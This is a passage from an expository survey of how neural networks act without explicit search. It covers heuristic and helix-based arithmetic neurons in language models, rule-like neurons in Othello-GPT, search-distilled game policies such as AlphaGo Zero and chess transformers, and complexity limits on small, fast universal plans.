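Later work confirmed that the neurons also matter when arithmetic is presented as code or word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons shared by all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the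 failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. However, the copied activity may already contain the right answer, so the repair is better evidence of where the model holds the answer than of how it computes it. The patterns were also less stable than the neurons, and on average only 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same classification in all three formats.

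### Circles, digits and rough estimates

Other studies of addition describe a more orderly mechanism. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles and along one line, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 is like a clock face with ten hours, so 17 is in the same place as 7. Adding 8 turns the hand forward eight hours, and the same happens on every circle at once. Earlier researchers had found this "Clock" algorithm in small networks trained only on addition that wraps around in this way.

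A helix with four circles needs nine numbers, a sine and a cosine for each circle and one for the line. At some layers of GPT-J, a helix for the sum described the network's state at the final position better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. For dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix fit worse than a general summary of the same size, which suggests that the models use additional structure for those tasks.

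Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B does addition down to single neurons. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. These neurons form separate groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the model uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers silenced all 28, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they silenced all the neurons in that layer except these 28, accuracy was still 86%.

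The trigonometry shows why a neuron can add on a circle. If x and y are the angles of two numbers, the angle of their sum satisfies

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y,

so the network has to multiply something about one number by something about the other. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, on the calendar and clock questions, one reading depends on the starting point and the other on the number of steps to add.

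Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where much of this research took place, works through 6 + 8. The sum, 14, leaves remainders of 0, 4 and 4 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and the model finds all three at the same time. It needs larger circles to tell 14 from 24 or 34, but these are imprecise. On the circle of period 100, 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart, whereas on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues silenced just the two neurons for period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. To change an answer by moving its position on the circles, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so later layers may not use only the circles. Further training appears to refine the circles, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports sharper ones in fine-tuned copies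 of the same model.

Many of the rules in Nikankin and colleagues' list are what one would expect from looking at these circles one neuron at a time. A neuron that writes to the circle of period 2 looks like a rule about even results. One that writes to the circle of period 10 looks like a rule about last digits, and one that writes to the circle of period 100 responds to a broad range of results. But the list also includes remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13, which these periods don't explain. It also covers multiplication and division, which nobody has explained as cleanly.

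In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) instead identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. They tested each group by copying its activity from one sum into another. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the model's answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, only the intended digit changed in 51% of tests for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter version were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These sums involved no carrying, and the groups covered about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer. The researchers found similar groups in Gemma 2 9B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, so this division by digit does not depend on how a model reads numbers.

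Anthropic's researchers described another division of the work in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while a parallel pathway determines that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither pathway is enough alone, and a poor estimate can make the combined answer wrong by exactly ten. If the estimate were 89, for example, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in schools, rather than the method the researchers had found.

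### Local rules in Othello

In Othello, the learned rules look much less like parts of an algorithm. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained to predict which moves are legal from the list of moves so far. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it could learn the game's rules from them but not strategy.

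Earlier researchers showed that a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity gives the contents of each square, and that editing this activity changes which moves the network predicts. The network therefore seems to compute the board state first, then use it to compute the legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on a forum in 2024, investigated how the network does both.

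One neuron in an early layer applies a rule to four squares in a row. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. Another neuron suppresses the rule if B4 is empty. The rule applies only to these squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not by whom, though later layers usually correct the record. The network's record of a square often changes back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if many fallible rules were adding to and subtracting from it.

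For the second step, the researchers listed the 1,036 lines of discs that can make a move legal, about 17 for each square. They then tested each neuron as a detector by comparing its activity with 60,000 board positions. In layers 4 to 6, neurons devoted to a single move detected 75% of the lines almost perfectly, and 91% by a looser standard. "Clock" neurons respond to the number of moves played, regardless of which moves they were. This can be useful because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game.

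The evidence that the network uses these detectors is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Silencing a detector in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. In the last layer, silencing detectors raised it by 15 points, apparently because neurons there lower the probabilities of legal moves to make them equal. According to the report, the network might contain a short algorithm alongside the rules.

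Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, followed up with an automatic method. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the neuron's activity. Trees of at most four questions predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons with the trees that described them, but did much worse when they removed those neurons.

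Singh and colleagues also silenced the neurons for one line of discs and compared positions where that line made a move legal with positions where another line did. Outside the middle of the board, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the positions that depended on the silenced line, compared with 0.8% of the others. The difference shows that the neurons do what their trees describe. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute. The paper also mentions other research that found circuits for flipping discs that don't follow such rules. Local rules therefore describe about half of one layer well, but how the other half works is still an open question.

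Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggest why the network might have no single procedure for following a game. A person would update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and each layer can use only what lower layers worked out for earlier moves, so the network can't carry a finished board from one move to the next. One commenter thinks a bag of rules may be close to the best this design allows.

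### New situations

A bag of heuristics can handle inputs that never occurred in training, because new inputs are often new combinations of familiar patterns. A rule for results between 150 and 180, for example, applies to 226 − 68 whether or not that problem occurred in training, whereas a lookup table would need an entry for it. Combining rules also lets a small number of them cover many cases. Thirty rules, ten each for the hundreds, tens and units digits, can together pick out any of 1,000 answers, and ten more for a fourth digit would extend that to 10,000. Nikankin and colleagues' problems used numbers from 0 to 300, which makes 90,601 possible pairs for each operation. A table with one neuron for each pair would need that many neurons, but 3,200 were enough.

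Rules can also transfer to settings that look different. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that Claude's rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this rule with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The rule is an entry in a small table of single-digit sums, like the one in Levesque's pamphlet, but the model applies it to sums of any size and in contexts with no plus sign.

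Coverage remains partial, because a rule for a range of results contributes nothing outside that range. A network may also keep only the distinctions its task requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) retrained an Othello model to report the whole board and found that it often recovered just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. The model tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. By contrast, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy. The two results are compatible, since a network can contain information about the board without relying on all of it when it learns a new task.

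### How heuristic policies go wrong

Bags of heuristics are redundant, so damaging one rule rarely makes a decision wrong. Removing a whole type of arithmetic neuron left about two thirds of the affected problems correct, and silencing a single Othello detector hardly changed the prediction. A procedure whose steps each depend on the previous one would be more fragile. If a person doing a long addition misread an entry in the table of single-digit sums, every column that used that entry would be wrong.

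A bag of heuristics can improve a little at a time. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from the first checkpoint where it did arithmetic well to the final one. The rules accumulated gradually, and at each checkpoint, those that lasted to the end already provided, on average, 79% of all the rules' combined contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

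The characteristic errors come from unusual combinations, as with the stopped car. The evidence for this in real networks is still indirect. Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves, although a short program can apply the rules of Othello without error. The forum report suggests that these failures may be rare cases that the learned rules handle badly, but it includes no test of this. In arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failures had more matching rules on average, but those rules' total contribution to the correct answer was lower. The difference was small, but it suggests that a heuristic policy can fail in situations that its rules appear to cover, which makes its errors hard to predict from a list of its rules.

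An error can also arise after the rules have produced the correct sum. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from failed month questions into a plain addition problem, the model gave the correct sum (30 for this question) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, such as 30 into June. The same experiment sometimes produced 114 where 14 was correct, possibly because sums of months never reach 100 and the model doesn't set the hundreds digit for them.

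### Does "bag" mark a gap in understanding?

A sceptic can object that "bag of heuristics" describes the state of the research and not the network. Researchers who examine neurons one at a time might report a collection of separate rules because they have not yet seen how the neurons work together. The arithmetic studies give this objection some support. In 2024 the neurons looked like thousands of separate rules, and within two years other researchers had found circles and digit groups that organise many of them. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic through structured processes and "not merely through heuristics".

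The claim makes testable predictions. If the rules are separate, removing one should mainly harm the cases that fit its pattern, and it did in both arithmetic and Othello. But this does not rule out a structured mechanism with parallel parts, because removing the neurons for one circle or one digit would also cause selective damage. The test excludes only one kind of algorithm, a single chain of steps in which every answer depends on every part.

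Stronger evidence comes from rules that no sensible algorithm would contain. The neuron for A4, B4 and C4 works in only one place on the board and ignores the colour of the discs, and later layers have to correct its output. A general procedure for flipping discs would check colour and treat every row alike. A better understanding of the network might explain why the rule exists, but it would not make the rule a step in that procedure.

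A network can also contain both an algorithm and heuristics. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studied networks that judge whether a path of links connects two points in a graph. Their computation separates into a heuristic part and an algorithmic part, which can trace paths of up to 3^L links with L layers. A two-layer network can therefore trace paths of up to nine links, and leaving longer paths out of its training data made it rely more on the algorithm. It is useful to ask how much each part of such a network contributes to a given answer.

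"Bag of heuristics" is best read as the claim that no description of the network's method is much shorter than a list of its rules. Finding a much shorter description that predicts the network's behaviour equally well would refute the claim, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for it. The claim looks doubtful for addition, where a description using a few circles replaces a long list of rules. It remains plausible for Othello, though only for the neurons that researchers can describe. Neither outcome would mean that these networks search, because both the circles and the local rules produce an answer without proposing candidate plans and testing them.

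## How the results of search are compressed into a policy

Addition and the rules of Othello both have short, exact procedures that involve no search, so it is not very surprising that a network can handle them without searching. No such procedure is known for playing chess well, and the strongest programs all search. A network can still learn some of what a search would find if someone runs the search on many positions in advance and trains the network on the answers. Unlike McDermott's table, the network is too small to store every answer, so it has to generalise.

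### Direct and amortised optimisation

Let x be a problem, y a possible answer, and L(x, y) a number that is lower for better answers. Direct optimisation solves each problem when it comes up:

y*(x) = the y that minimises L(x, y).

Amortised optimisation starts from a collection of problems x_1, x_2, … with known good answers y_1, y_2, …. It looks once for the parameters φ that make a function f reproduce those answers as closely as possible:

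φ* = the φ that minimises the average of D(y_i, f_φ(x_i)) over the collection,

where D measures how far the function's output is from the known answer. For a new problem x, the answer is then f_φ*(x). Nothing remains to be minimised at that point, and the cost of solving the original problems is spread over every later use.

The terms "direct optimisation" and "amortised optimisation" come from variational inference, a family of statistical methods for approximating probability distributions that are too hard to calculate exactly. A statistician with a million photographs might want, for each one, a distribution over the lighting conditions that produced it. Fitting a separate distribution to every photograph is direct optimisation, and training one network to turn any photograph into a distribution is amortised optimisation. Beren Millidge brought the distinction into AI safety, where he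 classed planners and tree search as direct and nearly all contemporary machine learning as amortised. Developers of language models can use direct optimisation by having a model write a hundred answers, scoring them all and keeping the best, or amortised optimisation by using the same scores in training so that the model's first answer is usually good.

Millidge argued that, with unlimited compute, a direct optimiser would find the best answer to a problem even if nothing like it had occurred before, while an amortised optimiser would only become a perfect model of its training data. He inferred that amortised systems should stay closer to their past behaviour and be less prone to sudden jumps in ability. Their safety would then depend on the choice of data as well as the objective.

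One commenter objected that this assumes a fixed collection of data. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, developers usually use extra compute to gather more experience. The data then include previously unseen outcomes, which an amortised policy can learn from. Game programs have worked this way for years, so Millidge's contrast better fits a network that imitates a fixed set of examples.

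Millidge thought that current networks were poorly suited to powerful search because they have a fixed number of layers and no obvious way to branch. A commenter replied that nobody knows what structure a direct optimiser needs, and that a fixed stack of layers might contain one without any visible loop. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) gives this reply some support, as it reports signs that one chess engine's network represents future moves internally. "Amortised" therefore describes how developers obtained a policy without specifying what the policy computes.

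### The policy-improvement loop

Amortised optimisation needs a supply of good answers, and a game program can produce its own. The classic case is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained entirely on games against itself, starting from random play. Its network takes in the board and the recent moves. It outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

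1. The policy guides a search. The program explores a tree of possible continuations, one path at a time. At each position on the path it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions it has reached through that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The program therefore tries the network's favourites early, but the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. When the path leaves the known tree, the network evaluates the new position and the program updates the averages along the path.
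2. The search improves on the policy. After 1,600 such paths, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a probability π and picks its move accordingly. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own.
3. The policy learns from the search. When the game ends, the program records the winner as z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the third discourages large parameters.

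Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the second move leads to better positions, and visits the moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times, which makes the targets 25%, 70% and 5%. The second term of the formula is 1.09 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the targets. After enough training, the network ranks the second move first without searching, and the next search can use its 1,600 paths to look further along that line.

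The loop can also compress mistakes into the policy. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. If the network overrates the positions after a bad move, the search visits that move too often and training copies the error into the policy. The (z − v)² term works against this because the rules of Go, not the network, determine the result of a finished game.

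Silver and colleagues trained the final version of AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days on 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. By the usual formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though nobody can measure a gap that wide directly.

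The bare network was still a strong player. With a single evaluation per move, it came within 89 points of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which rated 3,144 in the same tournament while searching on 176 graphics processors. That earlier program's search did not train the network, however. The search that did was far stronger, and most of its advantage was lost in compression.

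### A chess policy trained on engine evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the compression step once rather than in a loop. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move, covering about 530 million positions. The evaluations would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network scores highest.

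The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, counting only solutions in which every move was correct. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, solved 95.6% while searching 400 paths per move. The network could not have achieved these results by memorizing positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions occur in the training data.

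The network did much worse against other programs, with a rating of 2299. The 50-millisecond Stockfish that had supplied its training data was rated 2713, so the network would score about 8% against it. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the network's rating was lower against programs than against people. The two pools of players are hard to compare, people resign lost games that a program would play on, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more severely.

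The network also had some help in earning its rating against humans. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced win as 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the network scored many moves in a winning position about equally. In one game, a smaller version chose a mate in five over a mate in three. Because the network keeps no record of its earlier choices, it may switch between winning plans until it blunders or the game is drawn. The researchers therefore added a check. If the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked first. They also added a rule against repeating a position three times, because the network's input is only the current board.

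These additions do not explain how the network reached winning positions, but they do show that the compression lost information about how to finish the game. A search that finds a mate in three also finds the moves that complete it, while the network learned only that the position was won.

Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to examine a position at the standard of the training data. Even if the network took no time to run, it would have to choose about 510 million moves, or play some 13 million games, to amortise the engine time spent on its training labels. In practice it does take time to run, and Ruoss and colleagues say that it is too slow for computer tournaments with limited compute. Their aim was to find out whether compression was possible, and in this case it didn't reduce the computation needed to play.

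### Does scoring every move count as search?

In a literal sense, a program that lists the legal moves, scores each and plays the best searches over plans one move long. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) accordingly describes Ruoss and colleagues' player as a depth-one move selector.

The label fits some versions better than others. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to evaluate positions instead of moves. To use it, the program must apply the rules of chess to each legal move and evaluate each resulting position, so it has a world model and looks one step ahead. The main version receives a position and the name of a move, and never constructs the next position. A third version receives only the position and outputs a probability for every move at once, as AlphaGo Zero's policy does. If that counted as search, so would the computation in almost any network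 with several outputs, including the arithmetic networks in the previous section.

In tests with small networks, the third version solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the main version. The main version's one-step comparison explains at most part of this gap. Scoring moves separately also yields about 30 times as many training examples from the same games, and when Ruoss and colleagues gave all versions equal amounts of data, they found that the extra examples had accounted for much of the difference.

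*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested one network with and without a step of search. The network rated 2374 when it evaluated the position once and played its most probable move. When it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best move, it rated 92 points higher, at 2466, but used about 20 times the computation. Its rating with a single evaluation was already above the 2299 of Ruoss and colleagues' network, so strong play does not depend on scoring moves one by one.

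### Stronger policies without search

Monroe and colleagues trained their 191-million-parameter network on games that the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. As in AlphaGo Zero's loop, the network learned to predict the share of the search that went to each move. Much of the improvement came from a design suited to chess, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and adjusts which squares influence one another according to the position. For example, the network can connect a rook with the squares it could reach. A single evaluation takes less than a fiftieth of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' player uses per move.

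A better compressed policy also improves search. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network in the full Leela engine with the new one, which was similar in size, the engine gained more than 100 points. Versions of Leela with such networks have beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the same network by removing search from its training. They argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one, because the share of a search's visits that a move receives is only a rough guide to how well the move works for a player who cannot search afterwards. The training positions also come from games between searching players, and a weaker player without search will reach different positions. They therefore had the network play itself without search for 2,000 training steps and rewarded it for results, with a penalty for abandoning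 moves that the original network had rated highly.

The best version gained 16.6 points, give or take 8.3, and even that may be an overestimate because it was the best of many. On 100,000 puzzles, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and in 71% of these it had ranked the right move second. The training corrected 29% of the positions where the right move had ranked second. It corrected none of the 186 where the right move had ranked sixth or lower, and none of the 390 where the right move had a probability below 5%. A policy that learns only from the moves it tries is unlikely to recover a move that compression has left with very little probability, whereas a search might still find it.

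In another of their experiments, training the same network directly on puzzle solutions raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%, by far the largest gain in the study, but lowered its rating by 258 points. Puzzles are positions where a winning move exists, while most positions in a game have none, and a policy fitted to one kind of position can get worse at the other.

Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks, because the ratings used to support it come from fast online games or from matches between programs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only other games on record, five that Leela's network won against a player rated above 2100. Nobody has tested any of the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, where human opponents have time to calculate.

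### Long exact lines

A forced checkmate is a good test of what compression loses, since a single wrong move usually spoils it. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often the original network played such mates correctly from start to finish. The last column estimates how often the network found the first move, assuming that after a correct first move in a mate in five, for example, the rest is as hard as an average mate in four.

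| Length of the mate | Whole mate correct | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

The score declines partly because longer mates offer more chances to go wrong and partly because their first move is harder to find. A full search does not have this difficulty once it has examined the line to its end. Even so, finding the first move of a five-move mate three times in four from a single evaluation is impressive. The additional training also raised the score for whole four-move mates from 77% to 81%.

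AlphaGo Zero showed a similar weakness in Go. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps escaping by one step, often across the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early because each step is simple. AlphaGo Zero learned them much later than many subtler ideas, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A ladder's outcome can depend on a single stone at the far end of the board, so two positions that look almost the same may need opposite moves, but a function that generalises from similar examples will tend to treat them alike.

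More layers might let a network follow longer lines of play, with each layer carrying out another step. Ruoss and colleagues tested this by varying the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with two layers to 81% with sixteen, but was no higher with 32. This is weak evidence against a step-by-step search inside the network, since training may fail to make use of the extra layers.

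### Unusual positions

Amortised optimisation minimises an average, so rare positions have little influence. In Ruoss and colleagues' data, fewer than one position in 200 has a set of pieces that is possible only after a pawn promotion, such as three white queens. A network could misjudge all of these positions and still be right in 99.5% of cases.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed these positions from the data and trained a new 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's preferred move. They did not restrict its output to legal moves. Every move it chose on ordinary positions was legal, as were 97.2% of its moves on positions with extra pieces. In puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its king to attack.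 By copying Stockfish's moves, the network had evidently learned the rules of movement in a general form.

The quality of its moves declined more. The network chose Stockfish's top move in 56% of ordinary positions but in only 30% of those with extra pieces. On boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but just 2% matched Stockfish's. Some of these comparisons are uneven because agreement also depends on how many good moves a position offers. In puzzles, where usually only one move is good, unfamiliar pieces lowered agreement by less than three percentage points.

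Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but keeps nearly all the rules of ordinary chess. Its opponents were five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess the network finished third of six, well ahead of the level 2 version. In Chess960 it finished fifth, slightly behind level 1. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, so the shuffle has little effect on its play. On Lichess the network's ratings for the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571, perhaps because its human opponents also rely on familiar openings.

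In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network finished last, but it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though it had never trained to win this way. Capturing pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess, and it happened to suit Horde's rules. A search program would need a new definition of winning, but could then look for moves that lead to a win.

This network is much weaker than the best ones, so its results may not carry over to them. The evidence on Ruoss and colleagues' own network is less direct. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained simple classifiers to recognise six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity. Their best method was between 4 and 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960 positions than on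 ordinary ones. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the classifiers were also trained on ordinary positions, which may partly explain the drop. They also say that the network's play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, but they don't report a rating test.

### Thinking longer

A compressed policy uses the same amount of computation for every position, whether the best move is obvious or depends on one exact sequence of moves. Ginsberg's complaint that universal plans are rigid applies to these networks too. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, a Leela network was rated 2292 when it played its most probable move and 2858 when it guided a search of 400 paths. This gain required no further training, and a longer search could add more.

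Developers can recover part of that difference by training larger networks on more data. The ratings of Ruoss and colleagues' players rose from 2025 to 2299 as their networks grew from 9 million to 270 million parameters, but only 40 of those points came from the increase from 136 million to 270 million. We can't determine from these figures whether enough parameters would close the remaining gap, and for some problems there are proofs that no policy of manageable size can close it.

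## When no small policy without search exists

Ginsberg's counting argument shows that most conceivable policies are enormous, but it doesn't show that a policy for a simply described world must be, because such a policy isn't a random choice from all conceivable ones. Proofs from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, show that for some simply described tasks, every good policy must be either very large or very slow. These proofs depend on assumptions that nearly all specialists believe but nobody has proved.

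The proofs compare polynomial growth in the problem size n, such as n² or n³, with faster growth, such as 2^n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, checking a timetable for clashes is easy, but constructing one without clashes can be hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE.

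### Fast or small

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, defined Schoppers's universal plans precisely enough to prove theorems about them. In their definition, a plan may only recommend actions that are possible in the current state, and it must report success exactly when the goal holds. They call a plan complete if it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable from the starting state.

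A complete plan can be fast to use if it is allowed to be large. For a world described by n yes-or-no facts, a designer can compute the best action for each of the 2^n states and store these actions in a decision tree that tests one fact at a time. With 300 facts, the agent finds its action after 300 tests, but the tree has 2^300 leaves, as many as a lookup table would have entries.

A policy can also be small if it is allowed to be slow. The agent carries a planner, runs it at every step and takes the first action of the plan it finds. The planner's program stays the same length however large the problem is, and its memory can stay small too. To test whether one state can lead to another within a given number of actions, the planner tries every possible halfway state and tests each half in the same way, reusing the same memory each time. With 300 facts, keeping track of the halfway states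 takes roughly 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, but the test takes about 2^90,300 computation steps in the worst case.

The planner must find shortest plans, or the agent may never reach its goal. For example, if the goal is to switch on lamp A and lamp B doesn't matter, a planner that ignores plan length might return a plan that switches B off and then A on when B is on, and one that switches B on and then A on when B is off. Either plan would work if the agent carried it out in full, but an agent that replans after each action will switch B on and off forever. With shortest plans, each action brings the agent one step closer to the goal.

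Jonsson and colleagues proved that a complete plan cannot in general be both small and fast, unless a widely held belief about complexity is false. Here "small" means the plan and its working memory grow polynomially with the problem, and "fast" means the time to choose each action also grows polynomially.

### Hiding a logic puzzle in the starting state

The proof uses a puzzle called 3SAT, which gives a list of clauses. Each clause has three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is true". Solving the puzzle means deciding whether the variables can be set so that every clause is satisfied. 3SAT is NP-complete, which means it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for 3SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

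Jonsson and colleagues turn the puzzle into a planning task. For each of the n variables the agent has two switches, one for "true" and one for "false". It can turn on either switch if the other is off, but it can never turn a switch off. There is also a box for every possible clause over these variables, at most (2n)³ = 8n³ boxes. The agent may tick a box once it has turned on a switch that satisfies the box's clause. The goal is to tick every box.

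Each puzzle corresponds to a starting state in which every box is ticked except those for the puzzle's clauses. Suppose the two empty boxes are "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z". The agent can set x to true and tick the first box, then set y to false and tick the second. If it instead sets x and y to true and z to false, it can never tick the second box. The goal is reachable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and the agent must commit to the right settings to reach it.

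Every puzzle with n variables has the same actions and goal, and only the starting state differs, so one policy for this task would solve them all. A puzzle with 20 variables has 64,000 boxes and 40 switches, so the agent must finish or get stuck within 64,040 actions. If the policy chooses each action quickly, the whole run is quick, and its outcome shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

A small, fast policy for every n would place NP inside P/poly, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. The circuits only have to exist, even if nobody can find them, so the theorem applies whether a person wrote the policy or a training run of any length produced it. Jonsson and colleagues point out that Schoppers's variables can't avoid this result either. Letting the policy store information between actions wouldn't help, because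 the whole run would still be fast.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if NP were inside P/poly, the whole polynomial hierarchy would reduce to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of classes above NP, whose problems alternate between "there is" and "for every". The question "Is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins?" has three layers, and each additional layer seems to make the problems harder. If NP had small circuits, the question "For every x, is there a suitable y?" would become "Is there a small circuit that finds a suitable y for every x?", which puts "there is" first. Repeating this exchange would reduce any fixed number of layers to two. Specialists call this a collapse of the hierarchy and think it very unlikely.

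The only difficulty in the proof's task is choosing the right settings the first time. The task is otherwise simple, since no action has more than two preconditions, no action undoes anything, and the plans are short.

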